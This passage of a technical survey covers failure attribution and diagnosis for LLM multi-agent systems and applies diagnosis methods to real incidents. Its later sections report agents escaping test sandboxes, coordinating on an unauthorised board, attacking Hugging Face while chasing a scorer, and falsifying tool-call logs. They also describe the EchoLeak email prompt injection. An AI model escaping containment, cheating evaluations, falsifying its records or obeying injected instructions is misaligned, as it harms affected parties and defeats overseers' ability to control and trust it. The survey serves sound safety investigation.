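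The ten failure modes resemble a fault library, but they don't include what each failure would lead to, so AgentScope can't derive A's underpayment from any of them. As with a fault library, they work best on the faults they were written for. Bi and colleagues made a test set, AgentErrata, by inserting faults from their own ten categories into 303 successful runs. Using GPT-5.1 without access to the correct answer, AgentScope found the exact faulty step in 31.4% of these runs, compared with 3.3% for all-at-once and 1.3% for step-by-step.

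In the same comparison on Who&When, AgentScope had no advantage over step-by-step. Both scored 25.4% on the Algorithm-Generated runs, and step-by-step was slightly ahead on the Hand-Crafted ones. Bi and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which usually mark the first mistake, whereas AgentScope looks for the one with the greatest effect, often later in the same chain of errors. That may be part of the explanation, but on AgentErrata, AgentScope also had the benefit of a complete library, which someone investigating a new failure may not have.

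### BLADE: checking how each step used its sources

BLADE applies one general requirement whenever an agent uses information from an earlier step: the agent should preserve the meaning, not treat something uncertain as established, and respect the user's request. BLADE's system description is vague because it has no rules about what a particular step should produce. However, no LLM has to invent the description, because Guo and colleagues wrote the requirement and the user wrote the request, which BLADE only splits into sentences or list items.

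For each step, Jev estimates which earlier steps it depends on. BLADE selects at most two of them and has Jev classify how the later step used each one. The nine possible classifications fall into three groups: the step used its source properly, introduced an error, or passed on or repaired an existing error. Jev then processes the whole run again, together with these findings, and selects the decisive error.

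In one run, the agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent reported Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the error. BLADE's question separates the agent that misread the result from the agents that passed it on. In the payroll run, if S1 misread the timesheet and T1 correctly added up the wrong amounts, the question could likewise separate S1 from T1. Natan and colleagues make a similar distinction between faulty and conflicted actions.

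Guo and colleagues cite Reiter's theory and Doyle's 1979 work on truth maintenance as models for BLADE's last stage. In truth maintenance, a program revises its conclusions when the evidence for them changes. BLADE resembles these models only loosely, since it runs no solver and doesn't check whether its findings are consistent with one another. Jev may ignore any of the findings when it chooses a step, and because it returns only probabilities, the output doesn't include a reason for ignoring them.

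That freedom is useful because the findings are weak evidence for natural failures. In the Who&When runs, 11.9% of the steps where BLADE reported a new error were the labelled step, compared with 5.2% of the other steps. For the inserted mistakes in the Magentic-One runs of Who&When Pro, the figures were 59.5% and 9.8%.

### AgenTracer: learning from runs with known faults

AgenTracer uses a small model, Qwen3-8B, that its developers trained on more than 2,000 failed runs with labelled errors. It has no written rules. What the model learned about correct behaviour is in its weights, where nobody can read it, so AgenTracer has no system description and offers no guarantees.

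The labels came from both failed and successful runs. For each failed run, DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct answer and proposed a correction for each step in turn, and the program replayed the run from that step. The label went to the earliest step whose correction led to success. For each successful run, the program corrupted a step, and if the run then failed, that step received the label.

The program's developers say it replays each step once, in order from the first, and stops at the first success, so a lucky rerun can put the label on the wrong step. If the real error is at step 10 and irrelevant changes to earlier steps succeed 20% of the time, an earlier step has an 87% chance of getting the label. The true success rate may be much lower, but repeating each replay would have shown how many labels were wrong.

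During training, half of the model's reward was for naming the right agent and half was for naming the right step. An answer one step away from the labeled step earned 61% of the step reward, and an answer two steps away earned 14%.

AgenTracer's training raised Qwen3-8B's exact-step accuracy on the Algorithm-Generated runs from 5.6% to 37.3% when the model was not given the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4, which had no special training for the task, got 38.8%. On the Hand-Crafted runs, AgenTracer beat Claude Sonnet 4 by one run out of 58.

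AgenTracer's explanations also helped agents do better on their next attempt. When its developers gave the explanations to three multi-agent systems that had failed, performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. However, an explanation can help an agent without correctly identifying what went wrong the first time.

ReCast is also trained, but on activations rather than text. A frozen LLM reads the log, and a smaller network uses the LLM's activations to rank the steps. Jin and colleagues needed the smaller network because they had found that the step that caused a failure hardly stands out in those activations.

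### Following the error through a graph

CHIEF and EMFA build a graph of which steps used information from which others. CHIEF arranges the log into a hierarchy of causes and works backwards through it. EMFA starts at the step where the failure became visible and collects everything that step depended on. It then goes forward again while an LLM marks where each error appeared, spread or was corrected. EMFA also searches separately for loops where the agents keep trying the same thing without progress. The two searches together produce at most four candidates.

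The General Diagnostic Engine also tracks dependencies, but it derives them from the system description, so they are correct if the description is. In EMFA, an LLM infers most of the dependencies from the text. An LLM also decides whether correcting a candidate would have prevented the failure, without replaying any of the run.

### How much the structure adds to a plain judge

All of these systems end with a model that makes a judgment, so the important comparison is with the same model reading the raw log. Barke and colleagues made this comparison for AgentRx with GPT-5. They used 170 failed runs and asked for the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. That is a slightly different target from the one in Who&When, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier table. The figures are percentages of runs with exactly the right step, averaged over three attempts:

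| Runs | Judge alone | With violations | With checklist | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (39) | 29.9 | 42.7 | 30.8 | 39.3 |
| Other benchmarks, mixed (45) | 51.9 | 61.5 | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Magentic-One (44) | 32.6 | 34.1 | 32.6 | 35.6 |
| Flash (42) | 80.2 | 81.7 | 82.5 | 80.2 |

The violations helped the judge get about four or five more runs right on τ-bench and the mixed runs, but made almost no difference on the other two. Flash runs typically have only three steps, so there was little to narrow down. The largest gain came on τ-bench, which may be because the LLM could take its constraints from a written policy.

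Barke and colleagues also report that AgentRx improves step accuracy by an average of 75% relative to an adapted version of the Who&When method. On τ-bench, for example, step accuracy rises from 18.8% to 42.7%. The average uses the best AgentRx variant for each group of runs, which for Flash is the variant with the checklist but no violations.

The constraints showed no benefit in a cheaper version, in which the LLM writes all of them at once after reading the whole log. On the mixed runs, a judge given violations from that version scored 47.4%, compared with 51.9% without any. This difference is within the variation between attempts.

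BLADE correctly diagnosed five more runs than Jev alone out of 126 on the Algorithm-Generated set, and four more out of 58 on the Hand-Crafted set. Guo and colleagues tested whether the content of the findings mattered by attaching them to the wrong steps. On the 811 Magentic-One runs from Who&When Pro, this lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 76.7%, which is below Jev's score with no findings. But on the Algorithm-Generated runs, Jev still did slightly better with the misplaced findings than with none. Adding dependencies without findings about how the agents used them made little difference on most sets.

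EMFA shows the largest effect. When Liao and colleagues replaced the graph with an LLM that chose the candidates directly, but kept the same final check, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 29.4% on the Algorithm-Generated runs and from 32.8% to 19.0% on the Hand-Crafted ones.

That result is for GPT-4o, which is a poor judge of raw logs. Structure may help weaker models more, since it splits a long log into questions they can answer. AgentScope's scores on the Algorithm-Generated runs fit this explanation, because GPT-4o gained about 12 points and GPT-5.1 gained none. The τ-bench result does not fit it, because GPT-5 gained almost 13 points there.

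Using structure to rule out steps can also eliminate the right answer. FALAT, the method that looks for the smallest set of steps to correct, uses dependencies to discard unlikely candidates. When Guo and colleagues rebuilt it on Jev, it scored 37.3% on the Algorithm-Generated runs, compared with 50.0% for Jev with the whole log, though their version may be weaker than the original. BLADE avoids this risk by keeping every step available to the final judge.

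### A judge's opinion or a proof from an uncertain model

A judge model is easy to apply because it doesn't need a formal description of the agent. It can read an email and detect that the agent misunderstood it. But its answer isn't guaranteed to fit the evidence. Given only the two payments, a judge could name S2 as the only faulty step, although B's correct payment rules that out. It would also give one answer where there are four minimal diagnoses, and an investigator couldn't tell what it had left out.

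A formal engine would reject {S2} and return all four. None of the systems in this section runs such an engine, so their scores don't measure how well one would do on an LLM agent's log. Exact-step accuracy, the usual measure, would also suit it badly because it scores a single guess, and an engine that correctly reported "either S1 or T1" would get no clear score.

The engine's guarantees hold only if its system description is correct, and the quickest way to get a description of a new agent is to have an LLM write it. Suppose S1 used the old rate, as before, and the LLM misread the payroll policy and wrote that the bonus should be 40 instead of 60. The description now implies that both workers should receive 100. A received 100, which looks correct, and B received 120, which looks like an overpayment.

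The conflicts are now {S2, S3, T2} and {S1, S3, T1, T2}, and the minimal diagnoses are {S3}, {T2}, {S1, S2} and {S2, T1}. The list is complete, and every diagnosis on it is consistent with the model and the bank record. But the two single-step diagnoses, {S3} and {T2}, name steps that handled B's pay, and those steps worked. S2's correct bonus of 60 contradicts the mistaken rule, so the real fault in S1 appears only in a pair with S2, and an investigator who assumed a single fault would miss it.

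An engineer can at least find this mistake by comparing the line "the bonus is 40" with the payroll policy, without reading the log. The engineer could also test the rule on earlier payrolls that everyone agrees were correct, where it would raise false alarms. A judge that misread the policy in the same way might also blame S3, but the only trace of the misreading would be whatever explanation it wrote.

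Reviewing the rules this way is practical for a payroll with five steps, but an LLM may write hundreds of constraints for a long run. Barke and colleagues offer an optional stage in which an LLM removes constraints that are probably wrong, but somebody would need to verify those removals too. It would be reasonable to give the engine only the rules that a person has approved, such as those for payments and calculations, and to treat a judge's opinion about the remaining steps as a suspicion to test by replay.

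## Thin evidence and rival explanations

Even with a correct system description and a complete search, the payroll investigator has four minimal diagnoses: {S1}, {T1}, {S2, S3} and {S2, T2}. Having several is normal. According to Siddiqi and Huang, the number of diagnoses can grow exponentially with the number of components, although only one diagnosis matches the actual faults.

Several diagnoses of the payroll run remain because the investigator has only two numbers as evidence about its five steps. Natan and colleagues note that missing states often leave multiple diagnoses for learned policies too, as in the MountainCar run, where either of two steps could have failed first. An investigator can rank the diagnoses or look for more evidence. The General Diagnostic Engine (GDE) does both, and uses the ranking to decide what to look at next.

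### Ranking the diagnoses

De Kleer and Williams start from how often each component fails. If pᶜ is the probability that component c fails, and components fail independently, the probability of a diagnosis Δ before any observations is:

P(Δ) = (product of pᶜ for every c in Δ) × (product of 1 − pᶜ for every other c)

Suppose each payroll step fails with probability 0.1. {S1} means one step failed and four worked, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.066. A pair means two steps failed and three worked, so its probability is 0.1² × 0.9³, or about 0.007. Each single fault is nine times as likely as each pair. If the investigator counts only the four minimal diagnoses, {S1} and {T1} get 45% each and the two pairs get 5% each.

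GDE uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities after each new observation. The probability of a diagnosis drops to zero if the observation contradicts it and stays the same if the diagnosis predicted the observation. If a diagnosis predicted no particular value, GDE treats all m possible values as equally likely and divides the diagnosis's probability by m. It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. De Kleer and Williams found that they could usually skip the division by m without needing more measurements.

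Counting only minimal diagnoses is another shortcut. {S1, S2} is not minimal, but it is exactly as likely as {S2, S3}. If we include all 27 payroll diagnoses and don't divide by m, {S1} and {T1} fall to 32% each, and the other 25 share the remaining 36%.

### Choosing which record to read next

GDE measures the remaining uncertainty by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of diagnosis i. The entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and one bit when two diagnoses are equally likely. The four payroll diagnoses have an entropy of 1.47 bits.

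For each quantity x that the investigator could look up, GDE works out the entropy that would remain after each possible result vₖ, and takes the average:

Hₑ(x) = Σ P(x = vₖ) × H(after x = vₖ)

It recommends the quantity with the lowest expected entropy. If every diagnosis predicts a value for x, the expected reduction is simply the entropy of the predicted results. The best record to read is then the one whose contents are hardest to guess:

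| Record | What the four diagnoses predict | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| S1's output | 40 (45%) or 60 (55%) | 0.99 bits |
| S2's output | 60 (90%) or 40 (10%) | 0.47 bits |
| S3's output | 60 (95%) or 80 (5%) | 0.29 bits |

The investigator should therefore read S1's output first. If it shows 40, {S1} is the only one of the four diagnoses left. If it shows 60, the probability of {T1} rises to 82% and that of each pair to 9%. The investigator should then read S2's output, which is expected to provide 0.68 bits of information, compared with 0.44 for S3's. In this order, it takes an average of 1.65 records to narrow the four diagnoses to one. Starting with S2's output would always take two.

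The rule looks only one measurement ahead, because comparing every possible sequence would take too long. It also assumes that all measurements are equally easy to make. That may not hold for an agent, since one record may be in the log while another has to come from a bank that takes weeks to answer.

De Kleer and Williams also apply the rule to a chain of inverters with a known input and a wrong final output, and find that the best place to measure is halfway along. An investigator would similarly start in the middle of an agent's run if each step passes its result to the next.

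The next piece of evidence can also come from a new test. *Spectrum-Based Sequential Diagnosis* (Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues) describes a method that uses an estimate of entropy to choose which software test to run next and allows for several intermittent faults. An investigator who can't recover S1's output could similarly choose test timesheets for the payroll agent, but the results would show how S1 tends to behave rather than what it did in the original run.

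### How easily the ranking changes

GDE can assign a high probability to a wrong diagnosis. In one of de Kleer and Williams's examples, the circuit has the same structure as the payroll run, each component fails with probability 0.01, and the faulty components are the counterparts of S2 and T2. After measuring the counterpart of S1's output, GDE gives {T1} a probability of 94.2%, although T1 is healthy. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping once a diagnosis reaches a threshold such as 90%, or higher if a mistake would have serious consequences. With a 90% threshold, GDE would have stopped at this wrong diagnosis. Two more measurements raised the probability of the correct one, {S2, T2}, to 97.0%.

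They call this fault unusual because the two errors cancel out in one of the circuit's outputs. But the ranking is also sensitive to the failure rates. A chip's manufacturer may be able to supply these, but someone investigating a new agent would usually have to guess. If the payment steps T1 and T2 only call a reliable tool and fail 1% of the time, while the other steps still fail 10% of the time, {S1} rises to 82.5% and {T1} falls to 7.5%, below the 9.2% for {S2, S3}.

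The assumption that steps fail independently is even harder to justify for LLM agents, because every step may run on the same model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that extra agents may strengthen a mistake instead of catching it if they tend to fail in the same ways. In the payroll run, a single misreading could lead the agent to record 20 of the bonus as part of B's wages. The bonus would then come out as 40 and B's wages as 80, which are the values {S2, S3} requires.

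Suppose S3 fails in half of the runs in which S2 fails, while each step's overall failure rate stays at 10%. The probability of {S2, S3} rises from 5% to 20%. If S1's output then turns out to be 60, the probability of {T1} reaches only 63% instead of 82%. De Kleer and Williams acknowledge that their method assumes independent faults, and say that extending it to dependent ones would require a large amount of data.

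S1's output remains the most informative record in both of these payroll variations, so a rough ranking can still be a good guide to what to read next. This isn't guaranteed, because in the inverter example, raising the first inverter's failure rate from 1% to 2.5% moves the best measurement from the middle of the chain to just after that inverter.

### Faults that the log can never reveal

Sometimes no further reading of the log can separate two explanations. In 1995, Sampath and colleagues gave a definition of diagnosability that covers this problem. They treat a system as producing a sequence of events, of which only some appear in the record. A fault is diagnosable if, within a fixed number of events after it occurs, every possible run that matches the record contains the fault. Writing P(s) for the recorded part of a run s, a fault f is diagnosable if there is a number n such that:

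for every run s that ends in f, every continuation t of at least n events, and every possible run w: if P(w) = P(st), then w contains f

A fault is undiagnosable if a faulty run and a healthy run can leave the same observations for ever.

A log that records an agent's tool calls but not the text it retrieves can have this defect. Suppose the payroll agent looks up worker A's hours, multiplies them by 10 and adds a bonus of 60. The fault in question is that the agent misreads the timesheet:

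| Event | Healthy run | Faulty run | Recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent requests A's timesheet | Same request | Same request | Yes |
| The tool returns the timesheet | "4 hours" | "6 hours" | No |
| The agent computes A's wages | 40 | 40, after reading 6 as 4 | No |
| The agent pays A | 100 | 100 | Yes |

The two logs are identical, and the same thing could happen every month, so years of further entries might not show whether the agent misreads timesheets. Recording the text the tool returns fixes this. If the log shows "6 hours" followed by a payment of 100, the agent misread the timesheet, and if it shows "4 hours", the agent read it correctly.

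Recording S1's output would not help, because it is 40 in both runs. Yet that output was the most informative record for finding which step went wrong. A log that is detailed enough to answer one question can therefore be useless for another. Even the returned text would not reveal that a faulty time clock had recorded four hours when A had worked six. To detect that error, the investigator would need a separate record of A's hours.

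Engineers can look for such gaps before anything goes wrong. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2009) reviews algorithms that check whether faults are diagnosable in discrete-event systems and in systems with timing constraints. In essence, the check searches a model of the system for a faulty run and a healthy run that could produce the same record indefinitely. Someone must first write that model and include the ways an LLM might misread a document.

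### How much fuller records help

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how missing records affect the diagnosis of failures in LLM agents. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems that browse the web, answer questions or fix software. For each step they saved the output and the complete input, including instructions, earlier messages and anything the software had added. They also saved metadata, such as the agents' configuration and the system's design. Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each run.

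Chen and colleagues then gave the records to a diagnosis program built on GPT-4o, with some of the information removed. The program could look up individual steps and knew the correct result of the task. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Available record | Responsible component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66 | 30 |
| No metadata | 57 | 23 |
| No step inputs | 56 | 19 |
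| Neither | 54 | 17 |

The reported 76% improvement in step accuracy is a relative gain, from 17% to 30%. Removing the inputs lowered accuracy more than removing the metadata did, and an investigator would look in the inputs to find the timesheet as the agent received it. Chen and colleagues also examined the failures in Who&When, whose logs contain only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of those failures.

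The program still named the wrong step in 70% of runs when it had the full record and the correct result of the task, so missing records are only part of the difficulty. Letting it change a suspected step and replay the next three raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. When it wasn't given the correct result, accuracy was 26.1% without replay and 27.6% with it. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might make better use of the full record.

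### Experts who flag different steps

Most benchmarks assume that each failure has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by having three experts label the same 289 runs. There were 169 runs from Magentic-One, averaging 33 steps, and 120 from CaptainAgent, averaging eight. The experts had from five to more than ten years of relevant experience. Working separately, they marked each step as failure-inducing or not, gave a reason and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

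The experts often disagreed. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. MP-Bench, the benchmark by In and colleagues, includes all the experts' answers and ranks the steps in each run by how many experts flagged them.

To test LLMs, they had each model analyze every log three times and ranked the steps by how often the model flagged them. They compared this ranking with the experts' using nDCG, which is 1 for a perfect match and penalizes mistakes near the top most heavily. On the Magentic-One runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random ranking. On the shorter CaptainAgent runs, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31. Combining three models, each used once per log, raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82. But o3-mini scored only 0.39 on the shorter runs.

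On earlier benchmarks, LLMs scored poorly at finding the faulty step, and In and colleagues conclude that this was because the benchmarks accepted only one answer. Their results don't establish this, because the researchers changed the question as well as the scoring. They told experts to mark every incorrect action, including repeats of the same mistake, whereas the task in Who&When is to find the decisive error. They did not test whether the same models could pick out the decisive error in these logs, so a model might find many of the mistakes and still fail to identify which one was decisive.

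The agreement figures need the same caution. Three experts could flag different minor slips and still agree on which mistake caused the failure. The percentages also leave out every step that no expert flagged, even though the experts agreed on those.

### Missing evidence, several causes or unclear definitions

Experts can disagree for several reasons, including ordinary mistakes. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, distinguishes between annotators missing information, choosing the wrong label, and really disagreeing. Its remedy is to have someone review the disputed cases. MP-Bench combined its experts' answers without such a review, so its figures can't show how many of the steps flagged by only one expert were oversights by the other two.

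Missing evidence probably explains some of the disagreement in MP-Bench, because its logs record what each agent did but not the full input it received. Missing evidence is unlikely to explain all the disagreement, because Chen and colleagues' annotators had the full inputs and their first-round agreement was still only 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the component, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their paper doesn't make clear how many runs more than one person labelled in that round.

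Experts can also disagree because a failure has several true causes. If S1 uses the old pay rate and a later check approves the wrong total, correcting either would prevent the failure, so an expert who flags S1 and one who flags the check are both right. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a study of agents that test computer systems for security weaknesses, allows several root causes for each failed run because different breakdowns can interact. *DeFA* (2026), an attribution tool, must return only one step. When correcting any of several steps would have rescued the run, it uses an LLM to compare how directly each one explains the failure, and two careful experts could easily disagree about that.

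In the same example, the answer also depends on how the cause is defined. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, which is S1. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. Under their rule, a later step that was responsible for catching the mistake gets the blame, so the answer is the check. Two benchmarks could therefore label the same run differently without either being wrong.

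It can even be unclear whether a step was wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that long tasks have many valid solution paths, so the correctness of a single step is ill-defined. For example, In and colleagues describe one analyst who expects the agents to search the web first and another who accepts starting with code.

Some disagreement persists even when the evidence is complete and there is only one right answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked annotators to find the first false step in written physics solutions. Everything the annotators needed was on the page, and a solution can have only one first false step. The researchers didn't ask which error mattered most to the final answer, because they considered that judgement less reliable.

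In a pilot with 18 solutions, six annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time, or 64% if a difference of one step counted as agreement. In discussion, the largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning, such as trying an approach and abandoning it. The team wrote a rule for this before the main study. In the main study, physicists' labels matched those from a debate between two AI models in 51.4% of the cases where both named a step, compared with 15.1% by chance.

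This evidence comes from physics solutions rather than agent logs, and the main study compared people with AI models rather than with other people. Still, the results suggest that even with complete records and a precise definition, there would be a good deal of disagreement about the exact step because it is hard to find.

Agreeing on definitions seems to help annotators classify failures the same way. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators classified LLM failures, then discussed what the categories meant. Before the discussion, they agreed on 71.4% of 21 cases from one dataset and 50.0% of 16 cases from another. Afterwards, agreement on the same kind of classification reached 88.2%. The samples are small, and discussion can also make one annotator defer to the other.

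### What a single-answer benchmark measures

For each failed run, Who&When keeps only the step that its labellers settled on, so a program's exact-step score measures how often it picks the same step. To score well, a program has to find the errors and also follow the labellers' convention for choosing among them. In the payroll run with the failed check, naming the check would be wrong under Zhang and colleagues' definition but right under Chen and colleagues'.

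Some labels come mainly from LLMs. Jin and colleagues had three models each name the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. In 766 runs, all the valid answers agreed. In 346, two of the three agreed, and the researchers accepted the majority answer. The remaining 384 went to manual review. The models may make the same mistakes, so even a unanimous label can be wrong, and a program that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct.

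One alternative is to return several candidate steps and state how reliable the set is. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to decide how large a set of answers needs to be:

1. A scoring program estimates how likely any stretch of a log is to contain the decisive error.
2. On failed runs that already have labels, the method works out how strict a score threshold could be without cutting off the labelled step.
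3. It sets the threshold so that the chosen share of labelled steps, such as 90%, would survive, with a small adjustment for the number of runs.
4. On a new run, it removes steps from both ends of the log as far as the threshold allows, and returns the stretch that remains.

If the new run comes from the same population as the labelled ones, the stretch contains the decisive error with at least the chosen probability, such as 90%. This holds even if the scoring program is poor, though the stretch may then be too long to be useful. The guarantee applies to the average over many runs, so it doesn't mean that a particular answer has a 90% chance of being right. It also doesn't cover incidents in systems unlike those in the labelled set.

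*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that applying the method separately to each step guarantees nothing about the whole run, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a whole run as one example. But they still assume a single decisive error, though they acknowledge that in practice small errors may accumulate into large ones. The guarantee also applies to the step the labellers chose, so its meaning depends on the convention they used.

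A drawback of returning an unbroken stretch is that it can include steps that aren't leading suspects. In the payroll run, the leading suspects are S1 and T1, but any stretch that contains both also includes S2 and S3. Consistency-based diagnosis can list {S1} and {T1} without the steps between them. Feng and colleagues chose unbroken stretches because they want to return the agents to a point before the error and let them try again. The extra steps do little harm for that purpose, because restarting just before S1 repeats both suspect steps.

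## Using diagnosis in real incident investigations

Benchmark runs come with a log and an answer that someone has already labelled. After a real incident, there is no labelled answer, and the investigator must first obtain the records, often from the company whose agent did the harm.

### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to organise this work. They borrow from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's mistake back to the conditions and management behind it. Their framework sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

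- System factors come from the way developers built the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the situation in which the agent worked, including its task, its tools and the information it received.
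- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come last before the harm. To find out which factors applied, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The framework contains no formal logic, but its parts correspond fairly well to those of a diagnosis problem:

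| In the framework | In a diagnosis problem | In the payroll run |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive errors | Fault modes of individual steps | S1 misreads the timesheet |
| Contextual factors | Inputs, tools and other environment variables | The timesheet shows too few hours |
| System factors | Causes that several steps share | The scaffolding cuts off the end of every document |
| Activity logs | Observations | The bank record and S1's output |
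| System documentation | Part of the system description | The model version and a list of recent changes |
| Tool information | Rules for the tools and their connections | Any limit that the payment tool puts on a transfer |

Documentation supplies only part of the system description. It records how developers built the agent, but the analyst still has to write down what each step should have produced.

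The framework also has no procedure for ruling a cause out. An investigator can use it to list possible causes and the records relevant to each. In the payroll run, it would lead an investigator to check the bonus step, but it provides no way to use B's correct payment to rule out the bonus step as the only fault.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that outside researchers reported to Microsoft. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. The public record is consistent with two cognitive errors. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed them anyway. An investigator would need detailed logs, the model's reasoning and documentation of Microsoft's defences to tell which error occurred, but the public advisories include none of these.

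Such records may not exist for long. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if investigators need more time. They also recommend keeping the exact model version, its settings, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For the payroll agent, that would include the timesheet system's contents when S1 read it.

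### Who investigated the July 2026 incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that OpenAI was using to measure the hacking ability of two models. Hundreds of the agents escaped their isolated test environments and coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers. It published a technical report on August 26, just over five weeks after the alert that started its response. It reviewed the written reasoning and outputs from millions of past training and test runs.

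METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a second account on the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

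The evidence changed a good deal between visits. During the first, OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts that it had selected by looking for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the writers of only three. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

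For the third visit, OpenAI expanded the records to include almost every agent that had used the board. METR repeated the test with another 100 messages, found the exact action behind 93 of them and probably identified the agent behind six more. It estimates that the final records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other investigators could use this test to estimate how much of a record is missing without having the missing part.

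Neither report describes using a formal diagnosis engine, and no published investigation of an LLM agent incident appears to have used one. The investigators built timelines, had AI models count particular behaviours, and read selected passages. Remote Agent had a diagnosis engine in 1999, but engineers found the cause of its failure by other means.

### The causes that each report names

The two reports agree about the conditions that made the attack possible, but they differ on the agents' motive. Several possible causes also lay outside the questions that METR could investigate:

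| Possible cause | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no intended solution | Drove agents to look for ways to cheat | "A significant factor" |
| Long, persistent runs | Gave agents time for ambitious joint projects | One of three main factors |
| Contact between agents | Played "a critical role" | One of three main factors |
| A false belief about scoring | The main motive for most agents, according to labels that METR did not check carefully | Says agents were looking for solutions to their tasks |
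| Rewards during training | Outside its scope | Reinforced cheating and unauthorised communication |
| Missed warnings | Outside its scope | Some "could have triggered an earlier response" |

OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved, though such tasks made up 22% of the benchmark (198 of 898). These figures can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time, because hard tasks tend to keep agents working longer, and OpenAI also found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the board.

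METR reports that the agents had found a way to produce passing answers within hours, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

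A false belief therefore seems to have contributed to the attack, but correcting that belief might not have prevented it. METR had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs, so at least 86 had both labels. As with the two people throwing rocks at a bottle, removing one cause might have left another that was enough to cause the attack.

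METR calls its answers preliminary and is less confident in them than in its findings about simpler incidents. OpenAI is also cautious about the role of training, which it says "likely" made the idea of an improvised message board more obvious to the agents.

### When a log entry may be false

In at least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls, so the log showed an action or result different from what had happened. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise, but its search missed some it knew about, and careful falsification would be harder to detect. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR had not read OpenAI's report before publication, so METR's account doesn't address this difference.

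Treating each doubtful record as one more component makes the list of diagnoses longer. Let LA and LB be the bank's entries for workers A and B, each of which matches the actual payment unless it is abnormal. The two minimal conflicts grow to {S1, S2, T1, LA} and {S1, S3, T1, T2, LA, LB}. The four minimal diagnoses from before are still on the list, and there are two new ones:

| New minimal diagnosis | What must have happened |
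|---|---|
| {LA} | A received the full 120, and the entry for A is false |
| {S2, LB} | The bonus came out as 40, both workers received 100, and the entry for B is false |

If we count the larger sets too, the number of diagnoses rises from 27 to 119. Each additional doubtful entry doubles the number of sets to consider. A 40-step run with one doubtful entry per step has 80 components instead of 40, so the number of possible pairs of faults rises from 780 to 3,160.

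Doubtful log entries are also less useful for ruling out a step. Suppose the investigator finds an entry, L1, showing that S1 produced 60. If L1 is reliable, S1 no longer appears in any minimal diagnosis. But if L1 may be false, {S1, L1} replaces {S1} on the list. The new diagnosis is that S1 produced 40 and the log falsely shows 60.

The likelihood of {S1, L1} depends on why the log entry might be false. Suppose each step fails 10% of the time, and entries are wrong 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. {T1} is then 99 times as likely as {S1, L1}. But an agent may falsify its log because something went wrong. If the entry is false in half of the runs in which S1 fails, {T1} is only about twice as likely. Assuming that faults are independent is therefore especially risky when an agent can change its own records.

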